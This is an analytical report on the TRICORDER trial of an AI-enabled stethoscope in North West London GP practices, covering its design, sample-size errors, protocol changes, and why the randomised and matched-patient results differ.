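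Without this restriction, sensitivity can be far lower. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*, another review, cites a study in which Eko's murmur software had a sensitivity of 39% and a specificity of 82% for valve disease. It also cites validation work with a sensitivity of 86% for abnormal murmurs, which are easier to detect than valve disease.

The comparison with clinicians was also uneven, because the coordinators' job was to obtain a good recording while the clinicians were providing routine care. Eko also had a stake in the outcome. The Hospitalist covered what seems to be the same study at an earlier meeting and reported that Eko funded it, though Rancier declared no relevant conflicts. The senior author, Rosalie McDonough, was one of the Eko employees who worked on the American ejection fraction study.

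### A British algorithm trained on scans

In *Development and validation of AI-Enhanced auscultation for valvular heart disease screening*, a Cambridge-led group (McDonald, Gales and colleagues, 2026) addressed silent valve disease by training a network to predict the echocardiogram result instead of the presence of a murmur. This is not the algorithm in TRICORDER, although Bachtiger and Kelshiker are co-authors and some of the recordings came from an Eko DUO.

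The researchers trained the network on recordings and scans from 1,504 British patients and tested it on another 263. The median age of all 1,767 was 74. They counted any narrowed valve, or a moderate or severe leak, as significant disease. The area under the curve was 0.83. At the chosen threshold, sensitivity was 72% and specificity 82%, well below the headline figures from the American study. But the network had a harder task, because it had to find significant valve disease whether or not anyone could hear it, and because the researchers kept the poor recordings.

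The network's sensitivity varied widely with the type and severity of disease. It found 98% of patients with a severely narrowed aortic valve and 94% of those with a severely leaking mitral valve. For moderate mitral leaks, it found 75% in the test group and only 50% in the larger training group, where the researchers tested each patient with a version of the network trained without that patient's data. Murmur detectors also miss many mitral leaks. McDonald and colleagues report that the earlier Eko algorithm tested by Chorba's team had 93% sensitivity for at least moderate-to-severe narrowing of the aortic valve and 66% for mitral leaks of the same grade.

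With recordings from all four standard positions, the British network detected 93% of patients with significant aortic narrowing and 84% of those with significant mitral leaks. With recordings from only the pulmonary position, where TRICORDER's clinicians recorded, it detected 68% and 60%. Eko's algorithm was trained on different recordings and may not lose as much sensitivity.

Fourteen GPs listened to the same test recordings and did worse than the network, with a combined sensitivity of 62% and specificity of 64%. They listened through headphones and knew only each patient's sex, whereas a GP at the bedside can move the stethoscope, ask about symptoms and feel the pulse.

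None of these studies tested the atrial fibrillation algorithm, for which the public figures come from Eko's own test.

### Why accuracy can fall in an ordinary consultation

A test's sensitivity and specificity depend on who takes it. In the British results for leaking mitral valves, the network found 90% of severe leaks and 50% of moderate ones in the training group. At those rates, its overall sensitivity would be 70% in a hospital clinic where half of the patients with leaks had severe ones, but 54% in a GP's surgery where only a tenth did. The network would detect each grade as well in the surgery as in the clinic, but more of the leaks in the surgery would be moderate, and it misses those more often.

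In the British study, 87% of the patients with significant valve disease came from hospitals, while 68% of those without it came from primary care. Separating such different groups is probably easier than picking out the few people with valve disease in a general practice.

The ejection fraction studies differed just as much in their patients. This table uses the best single recording position for London and Nigeria, and an ejection fraction below 40% for Nigeria:

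| Study | Share with low ejection fraction | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged patients who had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachtiger and colleagues, London | 10% | 85% | 70% | 24% |
| Guo and colleagues, United States | 7% | 78% | 78% | 20% |
| DAMSUN-HF, Ghana | 59% | 97% | 76% | 85% |
| Adedinsewo and colleagues, Nigeria | 4% | 95% | 92% | 29% |

Specificity was almost the same in Ghana and the United States, but a flagged patient in Ghana was four times as likely as one in the United States to have a low ejection fraction, mainly because low ejection fraction was much more common among the patients there. None of the four teams recruited people as they came to see a GP. Bachtiger and colleagues warned that results could differ in a group with less disease, and asked for studies in primary care.

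Specificity could be higher in general practice, where more people have healthy hearts. Doctors refer people for an echocardiogram because something seems wrong, and many of those without a low ejection fraction have another heart problem that can mislead the algorithm. Whether this advantage outweighs the differences that count against the device depends on whom the GP examines. If those patients are mostly breathless people in their seventies and eighties, the 71% specificity that Guo and colleagues found in the over-70s is a more realistic guide than their overall figure.

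The way the recording is made may also affect accuracy. In the British valve study, patients sat upright with a bare chest and breathed normally while a cardiologist, physiologist or research nurse held the stethoscope. A GP with a short appointment may have to record a restless patient in a noisy room. All 15 operators in London had the same training, but the algorithm's accuracy still differed among the three who recruited the most patients. The team did not test whether a second recording of the same patient would give the same result.

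Finally, published accuracy figures often leave out patients for whom the software gave no answer. In London, the algorithm flagged 84 of the 99 patients with a low ejection fraction who had a usable recording at the pulmonary position. Including the six who had no usable recording there, it found 84 of 105, or 80%, rather than the published 84.8%. The difference was larger in the American study. Based on its published percentages, only about 178 of the 210 patients with a low ejection fraction received a result, and the software flagged about 138 of them. That is 66% of the 210, compared with the reported 77.5%. Repeating failed recordings would produce a result for some of the patients left out.

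## How the trial was designed

Kelshiker and colleagues designed TRICORDER to find out what happens when GPs have an AI stethoscope available and decide for themselves when to use it. The trial was pragmatic, meaning it tested the device in everyday care, and the team set no minimum amount of use. Pillay stresses in *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!* that the researchers planned from the start to study what helped or hindered clinicians in using the device, as well as whether it led to more diagnoses.

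### Randomising practices instead of patients

The team used cluster randomisation, in which chance assigns whole practices to one arm of the trial. According to the protocol, they did so because the NHS standardises its clinical, financial and data-handling processes at the level of the practice. Cluster randomisation also avoids shrinking the difference between the two groups of patients. If a GP used the device on only some patients, finding unexpected heart failure in a few of them would probably make the GP more alert to it in everyone else. The launch announcement, Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust's *AI stethoscope rolled out to GP clinics in north west London*, describes patients as randomly allocated, but the team allocated only practices.

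An automated service called Sealed Envelope assigned practices to the two arms with equal probability. It kept upcoming assignments hidden, so nobody could steer an enthusiastic practice towards the device.

The trial was not masked, so practices, clinicians and patients all knew who had the AI stethoscope. Clinicians with the device might therefore have ordered more blood tests because they were in a heart failure trial, regardless of the algorithm's result. Control practices also knew about the trial. The protocol asked clinicians in both arms to complete a questionnaire at the start about their confidence in detecting and managing heart disease, which could have made control GPs more alert and narrowed the difference between the arms. Giving control practices the same stethoscope with its algorithms switched off would have isolated the effect of the algorithms, but the comparison would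 no longer have been with usual care.

### Which practices took part

A practice could join if it cared for adults, could order natriuretic peptide tests and could start the NICE pathway for suspected heart failure. The team excluded practices that did not see patients face to face or had poor internet connections. It estimated that about 350 practices in North West London and more than 50 in North Wales were eligible, and expected half of them to join. Local NHS bodies invited the practices, and the researchers followed up with those that expressed interest. Because practices volunteered, those that joined were probably keener on the device than the average practice.

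The team randomised 205 practices between 30 October 2023 and 22 May 2024:

| | AI stethoscope | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Practices | 96 | 109 |
| Registered patients | 701,933 | 851,242 |
| Average patients per practice | 7,312 | 7,810 |
| Average age of patients | 44.5 | 43.5 |

Hinze reports the ages in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*. If a coin toss decided each practice's group, a split at least this uneven would occur about 40% of the time, so it is no cause for suspicion. The one-year age difference should, if anything, have produced slightly more heart failure in the practices with the device.

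The trial had no entry criteria for patients, and patients did not sign research consent forms. They agreed verbally to the examination, as they would to any other. An ethics committee approved this arrangement because the device already had regulatory clearance and clinicians would use it only for its stated purpose. The committee gave its favourable opinion on 20 January 2023, according to *TRICORDER*, the Health Research Authority's public summary of the study. Because individual consent was not required, the researchers could count diagnoses among everyone registered at a practice, including people who would not have volunteered for a study.

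### What the practices received

Each practice in the intervention arm received an AI stethoscope for every consulting room, to replace the ordinary one. The trial's registry entry lists three to six per practice. Staff had one in-person training session, which the team planned to hold within two weeks of randomisation. Trainers installed the Eko app on each clinician's own smartphone, paired every phone with every stethoscope in the building, demonstrated a recording and explained what to do about a poor signal. They left instruction sheets next to the devices. The protocol required the team to keep a record of clinicians who refused to install the app.

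After that, clinicians chose when to use the device and on whom. Every six months, the researchers planned to email one clinician at each practice a report with the number of positive results and the percentages of patients with those results who had gone on to a specialist or started recommended treatment. They planned three reports in all, of which a practice would have received at most two in its first 12 months. The control practices continued to rely on clinical judgement to decide whom to investigate.

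### A guideline for acting on the results

NHS heart specialists in both regions approved a guideline on what to do with the algorithms' results. Kelshiker and colleagues call this a first for the NHS. The flow chart they submitted with the protocol covers heart failure and separates patients whom the GP already suspects of having it from those having a routine examination:

| GP's suspicion of heart failure | AI result | NT-proBNP, nanograms per litre | Next step |
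|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Low ejection fraction | Above 400 | Urgent specialist review; start drug treatment |
| Yes | Normal ejection fraction | Above 2,000 | Urgent specialist review |
| Yes | Normal ejection fraction | 400 to 2,000 | Routine specialist review |
| Yes | Normal ejection fraction | Below 400 | Consider another diagnosis |
| Little or none | Low ejection fraction | Above 400 | Urgent specialist review; start drug treatment |
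| Little or none | Low ejection fraction | Below 400 | Usual care |
| Little or none | Normal ejection fraction | No test | Usual care |

If the GP suspects heart failure, the patient has the blood test whatever the algorithm reports. This protects patients with a preserved ejection fraction, whom the algorithm does not look for. If the algorithm reports a low ejection fraction, a patient with suspected heart failure is seen sooner. For example, with an NT-proBNP of 1,000, NICE recommends a routine referral, but the regional guideline makes it urgent. The GP also starts treatment before an echocardiogram has confirmed the diagnosis. The chart offers low doses of heart failure drugs (bisoprolol, ramipril or an SGLT2 inhibitor), depending on the patient's kidney function, heart rate and blood pressure.

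A GP who follows the NICE guideline will order the blood test for a patient with suspected heart failure, with or without the device. The device can therefore add diagnoses mainly among patients whom nobody suspected of having heart failure, or among suspected cases whose GP would not otherwise have ordered the test. Figures from Lawson and colleagues suggest that the second group is large. But clinicians were free to ignore the guideline, and Kelshiker and colleagues acknowledged that uneven adherence could weaken the device's effect.

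### How the team counted diagnoses

The researchers counted diagnoses that staff had entered in patients' electronic records under a standard code, rather than examining patients or collecting forms from practices. They used a secure database called Discover-NOW, which combines GP and hospital records for North West London, an area with 2.8 million residents, and replaces names with codes to protect privacy. The team also planned to link each stethoscope result to the patient's record.

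The trial had two main endpoints, the outcomes researchers choose in advance to judge a trial. The first was the rate of new coded diagnoses of heart failure. The second was how those diagnoses divided between hospital admissions and community care, since a device that helps GPs find heart failure early should shift diagnoses out of hospital even if the total stays the same. The secondary endpoints included new diagnoses of atrial fibrillation and valve disease, costs, use of diagnostic tests, prescriptions of recommended drugs, pacemaker and defibrillator implants, and days patients spent healthy at home. The team also planned to measure how much clinicians used the device and what influenced their use.

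Using existing records saved practices a great deal of work and made it possible to follow more than 1.5 million people. But the trial does not count a patient as diagnosed if the GP enters a symptom code instead of a diagnosis or writes the diagnosis as free text. The records also cannot show how many people in either arm had undiagnosed heart failure.

The algorithm looks for a reduced ejection fraction, but the team counted all types of heart failure, for three reasons. Codes rarely record the type, so counting only the reduced type would have missed many genuine cases. The team also thought that taking part might lead clinicians to diagnose more heart failure of every type, and it wanted to avoid checking patients' notes by hand.

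This choice made an effect harder to detect. Suppose 63% of new diagnoses are of the reduced type, the share Fuat gives for people already diagnosed in England. If the device increased diagnoses of that type by 27% and left the others unchanged, total heart failure diagnoses would rise by only 17%.

Florian Klinglmueller objected to the main endpoint in a comment on StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026). He argued that a higher rate of diagnosis does not show that a test is accurate, because diagnosing people on the roll of a die would also raise it. Thomas Lumley, the biostatistician who wrote the post, agreed that a measure of diagnostic accuracy would probably have been a better main outcome. The objection is weaker if specialists confirm diagnoses with an echocardiogram, as NICE recommends, because random alerts would then mostly lead to normal scans. They would still uncover some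 real cases, though, by sending more people for tests. A rise in diagnoses would therefore have shown that supplying the device worked, but not that the algorithms were the reason. The effect on diagnoses is still more useful to a health service deciding whether to buy the device.

### How large an effect the team planned for

To decide how large the trial needed to be, Kelshiker and colleagues used the Discover-NOW records to estimate how many new heart failure diagnoses to expect under usual care, which was 0.62 per 1,000 patients a year. They wanted at least an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 0.79 per 1,000, which they considered clinically meaningful.

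The protocol gives this as a 22% increase, but 0.79 is about 27% higher than 0.62. The team probably divided the difference of 0.17 by the higher rate, which gives 22%, instead of by the lower one.

The protocol also gives the target as an increase from about 17 to 22 diagnoses per practice, which does not fit the rates. At 0.62 per 1,000, an average practice of 8,500 patients would make about 5 diagnoses a year. The rate appears to be the wrong figure, because Medcalf reports 1,984 new cases in the control practices over 12 months. That is 18 per practice, close to the protocol's 17, and about 2.3 per 1,000 registered patients, nearly four times the expected rate. The protocol's own introduction cites a European rate of 5 per 1,000 adults a year and calls it a likely underestimate.

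A further difficulty comes from randomising practices. Patients at the same practice share GPs and often live in similar circumstances, so they provide less information than the same number of patients chosen separately. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of patients per practice, and ICC, the intracluster correlation, measures how much more alike patients in the same practice are than patients from different practices. The team assumed an ICC of 0.01 and at least 60 examined patients per practice each year, or 6,000 in each arm of 100 practices. The design effect is then 1 + 59 × 0.01 = 1.59, so 6,000 patients provide as much information as about 3,800 independent ones.

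These numbers cannot produce the team's stated power. At the expected rates, 6,000 patients would yield about four diagnoses in one arm and five in the other, a difference that chance could easily explain. The main endpoint covers everyone on a practice's list, which raises the power, but with 8,500 patients per practice the same formula gives a design effect of 86, and the power is still far too low. The problem is probably the ICC, which the team took from an American trial of an algorithm for reading ECGs. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* reports that the trial covered 120 primary care teams and 22,641 patients, and that a low ejection fraction was diagnosed in 2.1% of patients with the algorithm and 1.6% without it. An ICC from a group in which the diagnosis was so common does not transfer well to one in which fewer than 1 in 1,000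 people were expected to receive it each year.

The faulty calculation did little harm because there were many more diagnoses than expected. The width of the confidence interval around the main result (0.86 to 1.02) implies that the trial had about an 80% chance of detecting a 13% rise, half the rise it was designed to detect.

The target was also ambitious given how often the team expected practices to use the stethoscope. For a practice that examined 60 patients a year to make five extra diagnoses, one in every 12 examinations would have to uncover heart failure that the practice would otherwise have missed that year.

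### The planned interim review

The protocol scheduled a review six months after the first practice joined. A steering committee that did not know which arm was which would check the main endpoints, the use of tests and hospital care, and how often clinicians used the device. Action would be required if practices averaged fewer than five recordings a month, if installation was unfinished, or if a difference in testing put patients at risk. Five a month equals the 60 examinations a year used in the sample-size calculation.

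The committee could respond by interviewing frequent and infrequent users, repeating the training, moving devices to new practices, supplying newer hardware and software, or connecting the device to electronic health records. Kelshiker and colleagues justified this flexibility by saying that the earlier accuracy studies made them confident the technology worked.

The threshold was a weak safeguard because it was an average. The 12,725 examinations in the published results average about 11 per practice per month, well above the threshold of five, although use was very uneven. The timing was also awkward, because the team was still randomising practices at the end of April 2024, six months after the first practice joined, and the newest ones would have had little time to use the device.

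The committee could not stop the trial at six months for lack of an effect, because referrals take time to become diagnoses. It could stop the trial as futile at 12 months if there was still no meaningful difference.

### Differences between the plan and the published trial

The original plan was to run the trial in both North West London and North Wales. The North Wales health board, Betsi Cadwaladr, serves 670,000 people, many in rural areas, and Kelshiker and colleagues argued that including both regions would make the patients unusually representative. Discover-NOW does not cover Wales, so local clinical staff were to count the diagnoses there and supply only totals. The registry entry mentions North Wales in its summary, but its full description refers only to North West London. If all 205 practices were in London, as Digital Health reports, the results come from one mostly urban part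 of England and provide little evidence about rural practices, where patients may live much further from a hospital that can scan them.

The published results cover 12 months, but the registry entry lists 24 months of follow-up for every endpoint, and the protocol describes a plan to enrol practices for 18 months. The shorter period left less time for slow referrals to end in a diagnosis, although a longer one would have helped only if clinicians had kept using the device.

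The statistical method appears to have changed too. The protocol specifies a mixed-effects logistic regression, which compares the odds that a patient receives a diagnosis and allows for differences between practices. The published trial reports an incidence rate ratio instead. When only about 2 patients in 1,000 receive a diagnosis in a year, odds and rates are almost identical, so this change is unlikely to have affected the conclusion.

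A more consequential difference is that the protocol does not describe the comparison that drew most of the news coverage, in which examined patients were matched with similar patients in control practices. The protocol commits the team to an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares all patients in the groups as randomised, whether or not anyone used the device on them. It also mentions measuring associations between use of the device and diagnoses.

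Kelshiker and colleagues submitted the protocol in December 2024, almost seven months after randomising the last practice, and *BMJ Open* published it on 21 May 2025. In the published peer review, the reviewer wrote a single sentence, saying that the team had dealt with issues raised previously. A protocol that appears this late offers less protection against changes made after researchers have seen their data. The registry entry provides some reassurance, since it lists the same two main endpoints and one copy shows a last update in July 2024, before any practice had completed 12 months.

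### Funding and Eko's role

Public bodies and charities paid for the trial. The largest known contribution is a £1.2 million award from the National Institute for Health and Care Research, according to Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust. The British Heart Foundation and Imperial Health Charity also contributed, and the protocol lists an NHS award for AI in health care. According to the protocol, the funders had no part in designing the study, writing the report or deciding to publish it.

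Kelshiker and colleagues also state that Eko had no part in the design, conduct, analysis or reporting. Pillay notes that practices received the devices free, and the Health Research Authority says local NHS organisations commissioned them. The senior author, Nicholas Peters, is an adviser to Eko. He helped to conceive and design the trial and takes overall responsibility for the protocol. None of the other authors declared a competing interest.

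Before they had any results, the investigators Bächtiger and Kelshiker also called the trial "a system-wide implementation of Eko's clinically effective AI technology" in the launch announcement. Such confidence could influence how researchers interpret their findings, but it could have had little effect on the count of heart failure diagnoses, because NHS staff entered those during ordinary care.

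## What the comparison of randomised practices found

Over 12 months, practices with the AI stethoscope diagnosed new heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of practices without it (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). Kelshiker and colleagues concluded that supplying the device had not significantly increased diagnoses. They also found no significant difference in whether patients were diagnosed in hospital or in the community. Hinze reports that diagnoses of atrial fibrillation and valve disease did not rise significantly either. These results are all from the intention-to-treat analysis, which included every registered patient, whether or not they were examined with the device.

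### Why the raw counts give a lower ratio

Medcalf gives the number of new heart failure cases in each arm. The usual-care practices had 642 more, but they also had about 150,000 more patients:

| | AI stethoscope | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| New heart failure diagnoses | 1,342 | 1,984 |
| Registered patients | 701,933 | 851,242 |
| Diagnoses per 1,000 registered patients | 1.91 | 2.33 |
| Average diagnoses per practice | 14 | 18 |

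Dividing 1.91 by 2.33 gives a crude ratio of 0.82, well below the published 0.94. At face value, practices with the device diagnosed 18% less heart failure. If every patient were treated as independent, the confidence interval would run from 0.77 to 0.88, which looks like a clear sign of harm.

The device could hardly have caused a gap of that size. At the usual-care rate, the intervention practices would have made 1,636 diagnoses, 294 more than they did. Clinicians recorded 12,725 examinations with the device, so one in every 43 would have had to prevent a diagnosis. Even if the examined patients had ten times the average risk, only about one in 43 would have been expected to receive a new diagnosis that year, and the device would have had to prevent every one of those diagnoses. The gap more likely comes from how the researchers calculated the published ratio, or from pre-existing differences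 between the practices.

Follow-up time is one possible explanation for the gap between the crude and published ratios. The published ratio uses patient-years, whereas the crude one uses the number of registered patients. Someone who dies or moves away contributes only part of a year. If the researchers followed intervention patients for an average of 10.5 months and control patients for 12, that alone would raise the crude ratio from 0.82 to 0.94. In the protocol, Kelshiker and colleagues planned to take each practice's baseline data on the date of its first examination with the device. Control practices had no such date, so follow-up may have started at different points in the two arms.

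Clustering can also change the ratio. The crude figure pools all the patients in an arm, so large practices dominate it. The planned statistical model gives small practices more influence because it treats each practice as having its own underlying rate. Suppose an arm had two practices with 5,000 patients and 10 diagnoses each, and a third with 20,000 patients and 60 diagnoses. Pooling them gives 2.7 diagnoses per 1,000 patients, but the average of the three practices' rates is 2.3. A few large control practices with many older patients could therefore lower the crude ratio more than the modelled one.

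Finally, the researchers may have adjusted for differences between the arms. If the control practices had already been diagnosing about 15% more heart failure before the trial, adjusting for that would close the gap. Age probably doesn't explain the gap, because the intervention patients were slightly older on average, so adjusting for age would tend to lower the ratio further. But average age is a poor measure of how many patients were in their late seventies and eighties, when heart failure is most common.

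The protocol lists no adjustments for the main comparison, and the published abstract gives neither the adjustments nor the patient-years in each arm. Some practices may also have supplied no usable data. The 1,342 cases would then come from fewer than 96 practices, and 1.91 would be too low. The exact reason for the difference between 0.82 and 0.94 is therefore unclear, but neither figure indicates an increase.

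### How large an increase the interval rules out

The upper end of the published interval is a 2% increase. If that were the true effect, the device would account for about 26 of the 1,342 diagnoses, or roughly one a year for every four practices. Kelshiker and colleagues designed the trial to detect about five extra diagnoses per practice.

A result of "no significant difference" can mean that a trial was too small to detect one. With about ten practices, a twentieth as many, the same ratio of 0.94 would have had an interval from roughly 0.64 to 1.38. Such a trial would have found no evidence of an effect, but the device might still have raised diagnoses by a third. TRICORDER was large enough to provide evidence against a large effect. On StatsChat, Thomas Lumley likewise reads the interval as evidence against a meaningful benefit, at least for heart failure.

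The true effect could lie slightly beyond the end of the interval. If the device truly raised diagnoses by 3%, about one trial in 50 would give a ratio as low as 0.94. If it raised them by 10%, fewer than one trial in 1,000 would. For these practices over these 12 months, the result rules out the 27% increase used in the trial's design.

The lower end of the interval, 0.86, would mean 14% fewer diagnoses. But if the device made no difference, chance would produce a ratio at least as far from 1 as the observed one about 15% of the time, which is too often to treat the result as evidence of harm.

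Counting every type of heart failure together could have hidden a large rise in diagnoses of heart failure with reduced ejection fraction only if diagnoses of other types fell. If 63% of new cases were of the reduced type and the device left the others unchanged, a 2% rise overall would mean a 3% rise in the reduced type. A 10% rise in the reduced type and a 12% fall in the rest would also come to about 2% overall. GPs might have missed more of the other types if "normal ejection fraction" results falsely reassured them about patients with stiff ventricles. There is no evidence that this happened, but it would have been hard to detect because GP records rarely give the type of heart failure.

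### Place of diagnosis and the other two conditions

Even with the same total number of diagnoses, the device would have been useful if it had moved some of them out of hospital. Bachtiger and colleagues had found that 68% of new heart failure diagnoses in North West London were made in hospital. If that share had fallen to 60% in the intervention arm, about 107 more patients would have been diagnosed in the community.

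Kelshiker and colleagues report only that the p-values for community and hospital diagnoses were above 0.05, meaning that if the device had no effect, chance would produce differences at least as large as those observed more than 5% of the time. They give no confidence interval, so a reader cannot tell exactly how large a shift is still possible. Judging roughly from the raw counts, the hospital share would have had to differ between the arms by 3 or 4 percentage points to reach significance, so the trial would very probably have detected a shift of 8 points.

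Under the protocol, the trial was to compare the ratio of hospital to community diagnoses, but the abstract describes the two kinds of diagnosis separately. A small fall in hospital diagnoses and a small rise in community ones could each be statistically non-significant even if the ratio between them changed clearly. Hinze, summarising the full paper, reports no significant shift towards diagnosis in the community.

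There is less evidence on atrial fibrillation and valve disease. Hinze reports no significant increase in either, and Pillay says their detection rates did not differ significantly between the two arms, but neither gives a ratio or an interval, and nor does the abstract. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether the trial ruled out a useful increase in detection or had too few cases to judge. The figures for atrial fibrillation would have been especially useful, because a GP can often confirm it with an ECG, without waiting for a scan, and any increase should have appeared well within 12 months.

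### What the result means for a health system

The intention-to-treat result is most useful to someone deciding whether to buy the device for a whole region. It estimates how diagnoses change when the NHS supplies the device on the trial's terms, including the effect of failed recordings, ignored alerts and patients who never went for their blood test. A health system doing the same would face these problems too. Because the trial assigned the device to practices at random, the estimate does not depend on which patients clinicians chose to examine.

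For the same reason, the result provides little evidence about how a single examination affects a patient. Clinicians used the device on fewer than 2% of registered patients, even assuming they never examined anyone twice. If an examination doubled the chance of a heart failure diagnosis and the examined patients were at average risk, total diagnoses would rise by only 1.8%, which is within the published interval. Medcalf reports much higher rates of diagnosis among examined patients and attributes the overall result mainly to inconsistent use, but those higher rates come from a comparison that was not randomised.

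Other ways of delivering an algorithm's results have increased diagnoses. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) reviewed ten studies published up to the end of 2025, before the TRICORDER results appeared. One was the American ECG trial from which the TRICORDER team took its estimate of clustering. In that trial, the odds ratio for a new diagnosis of low ejection fraction was 1.32 (confidence interval 1.01 to 1.61). The trial counted diagnoses of the condition the algorithm is designed to detect, so its effect was less diluted than an effect on all heart failure across a practice's whole patient list.

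Jain and colleagues also describe a trial of software that searches patients' records for signs of dementia. The software alone did not increase diagnoses (odds ratio 0.84, interval 0.63 to 1.11), but it did when clinics combined it with information that patients reported themselves (1.31, interval 1.05 to 1.64). So an algorithm that shows no effect when supplied in one way may still have an effect when supplied in another.

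### Outcomes beyond the number of diagnoses

More diagnoses would not by themselves have shown that patients were healthier. Some of the extra diagnoses might have been wrong, and a correct diagnosis helps only if effective treatment follows. A device that finds disease earlier can also raise the count in its first year by including patients who would otherwise have been diagnosed later. Earlier diagnosis can be valuable, but only if starting treatment sooner benefits the patient.

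There is little evidence on whether AI tools in general practice improve patient outcomes. Jain and colleagues found only two trials that measured outcomes of direct importance to patients, one in childhood asthma and one in musculoskeletal pain. Neither showed a benefit, and one measure of physical function favoured usual care. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, a review of randomised trials, found that follow-up ranged from 30 days to 18 months. It calls for longer trials to find out whether earlier diagnosis leads to earlier treatment and a better prognosis.

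The TRICORDER protocol included several outcomes closer to patients' health and to the NHS budget. The table compares the planned outcomes with the results in the Lancet abstract, Imperial's announcement, and the accounts by Hinze and Pillay:

| Planned outcome | Result in these accounts |
|---|---|
| New heart failure diagnoses | Ratio of 0.94 (0.86 to 1.02) |
| Hospital or community diagnosis of heart failure | No significant difference; size not given |
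| New atrial fibrillation diagnoses | No significant increase; size not given |
| New valve disease diagnoses | No significant increase; size not given |
| Use of the device, and what influenced it | Reported |
| Use of diagnostic tests | None |
| Prescriptions of recommended drugs | None |
| Pacemaker and defibrillator implants | None |
| Costs | None |
| Days spent healthy at home | None |

Kelshiker and colleagues wrote in the protocol that they would publish secondary outcomes in further papers. The trial's registry entry, which gave a completion date of December 2025, listed whether the device reduces costs as one of three main questions. The data to answer that question should be available, because Discover-NOW holds costs as well as medical records.

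Heart failure diagnoses did not rise, so a large improvement in heart failure treatment or in days at home is unlikely. Costs and test use are harder to predict from the main result, because GPs with the device may have ordered more blood tests and scans without diagnosing more disease. The NHS would then have paid for those tests as well as the devices and training.

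## What the comparison of examined patients found

Kelshiker and colleagues also ran a per-protocol analysis, which compared patients examined with the AI stethoscope with similar patients in the usual-care practices. Thomas Lumley, on StatsChat, quotes the results from the Lancet abstract:

| New diagnoses over 12 months | Incidence rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 2.33 | 1.28 to 4.26 |
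| Atrial fibrillation | 3.45 | 2.24 to 5.32 |
| Valve disease | 1.92 | 1.09 to 3.40 |

None of the intervals includes 1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain any of these differences. But the intervals are wide, and the one for heart failure ranges from a 28% increase to a fourfold increase. Medcalf reports "nearly twice" as many new heart failure cases, which is lower than the published ratio and closer to the ratio for valve disease.

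The width of the heart failure interval also suggests that it is based on few diagnoses. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, about 35 diagnoses among the examined patients and 15 among the controls would produce an interval this wide. The real numbers may be higher, because allowing for differences between practices would widen the interval. The randomised comparison, by contrast, included 3,326 diagnoses.

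Pillay reports that examined patients were also diagnosed sooner, for all three conditions, but doesn't say how much sooner or when the researchers started counting. If they counted from the examination for these patients and from a consultation for the control group, the finding adds little to the ratios, because a patient who sees a GP about breathlessness will usually get a heart failure diagnosis sooner than one who comes about a sore knee, whichever stethoscope the GP uses.

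### Who was compared with whom

According to Pillay, the researchers matched patients by propensity score, which is a patient's estimated probability of receiving the examination. A statistical model calculates the score from characteristics such as age and existing illnesses, and researchers then pair each examined patient with a control who has nearly the same score. For example, they might match a 78-year-old with high blood pressure and kidney disease to a slightly younger control who also has diabetes, if their scores are the same. Across many pairs, the two groups should be similar on every characteristic in the model, but the public accounts do not list which ones the team used.

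Controls needed at least one face-to-face consultation, but Lumley points out that the clinician didn't have to have listened to their heart. So even with perfect matching, the ratios would combine the effect of the algorithms with the effect of having any heart examination. Lumley says an AI stethoscope would have to do better than an ordinary stethoscope and a doctor's own judgement. To test that, the researchers would have needed controls whom a GP had examined with an ordinary stethoscope, and GPs may not record such examinations consistently enough for researchers to identify those patients.

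The analysis also left out about half of the patients examined with the device, because the team lacked the information to link them to their medical records. If every examination was of a different patient, each half contains about 6,400 people. Pillay reports that clinicians had to enter results by hand. If they recorded a patient's details more carefully when the result was worrying, the linked half would contain more people with heart disease. The team has not published a comparison of linked and unlinked patients, so nobody outside it can check whether the two halves differed.

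### Why randomisation no longer protects the comparison

Random assignment made the two groups of practices in TRICORDER, and the patients registered at them, similar on average in every respect, including those that nobody recorded. But clinicians in the intervention practices then chose which patients to examine, and the 12,725 examinations equal only about 1.8% of the number of registered patients. The per-protocol analysis compares the examined patients with controls whom the researchers selected in a different way.

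GPs usually have a reason to listen to someone's heart, such as breathlessness, swollen ankles or an irregular pulse. Patients with these signs are also more likely to be diagnosed with heart disease in the following months, whether or not their GP uses an AI stethoscope. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. The trial's guideline may have added to the confounding, because it gave GPs instructions for using the device's results in patients they already suspected of having heart failure.

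According to the full paper, as quoted by Florian Klinglmueller in a comment on Lumley's post, the examined patients were older than the others and more often had high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease. Digital Health describes all 12,725 as having breathlessness, fatigue or swelling in the lower legs or feet. The protocol did not require any of these symptoms, but if the description is even roughly right, the examined patients were much more likely than average to have heart failure.

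Matching can correct for age, blood pressure and kidney disease because these are in the records, but Klinglmueller doubts that it corrected for enough. A GP may type "breathless on stairs" as free text or not record it at all, and there is no standard code for a GP's suspicion. Two 75-year-old women with high blood pressure could have perfectly matching coded records even if one can no longer climb her stairs and the other has come to have her ears checked. The first is more likely both to have her heart examined and to have heart failure.

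The same problem could be worse for atrial fibrillation. As Lumley notes, a doctor can often detect it just by taking a pulse. A GP who feels an irregular pulse might well use the AI stethoscope, because it records an ECG in 15 seconds. Without the device, the same GP would probably have ordered a standard ECG and made the same diagnosis. The per-protocol analysis would count that patient in the device's favour. This may be one reason atrial fibrillation has the highest of the three ratios. But the ratio would also be high if the algorithm found many cases in people with no symptoms.

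The ratio would also be higher if the practices that used the device most were already unusually good at finding heart failure. Pillay reports that five practices made 34% of all the recordings. The controls came from other practices, so matching patients on their own characteristics would not remove differences in how actively their GPs look for heart disease.

Selection could have lowered the ratios if clinicians learning to use the new device tried it on healthy patients first. The ages and illnesses that Klinglmueller quotes suggest that this was not the main pattern.

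The algorithm's results could be used to separate the two explanations. If patients with a negative result also received far more diagnoses than their matched controls, the likely reason would be how clinicians chose which patients to examine, since the algorithm had not flagged anything. In the protocol, Kelshiker and colleagues planned a separate analysis of patients with a positive heart failure result, to see how closely those results were linked to later diagnoses. The abstract does not include this analysis.

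### Three readings of the same result

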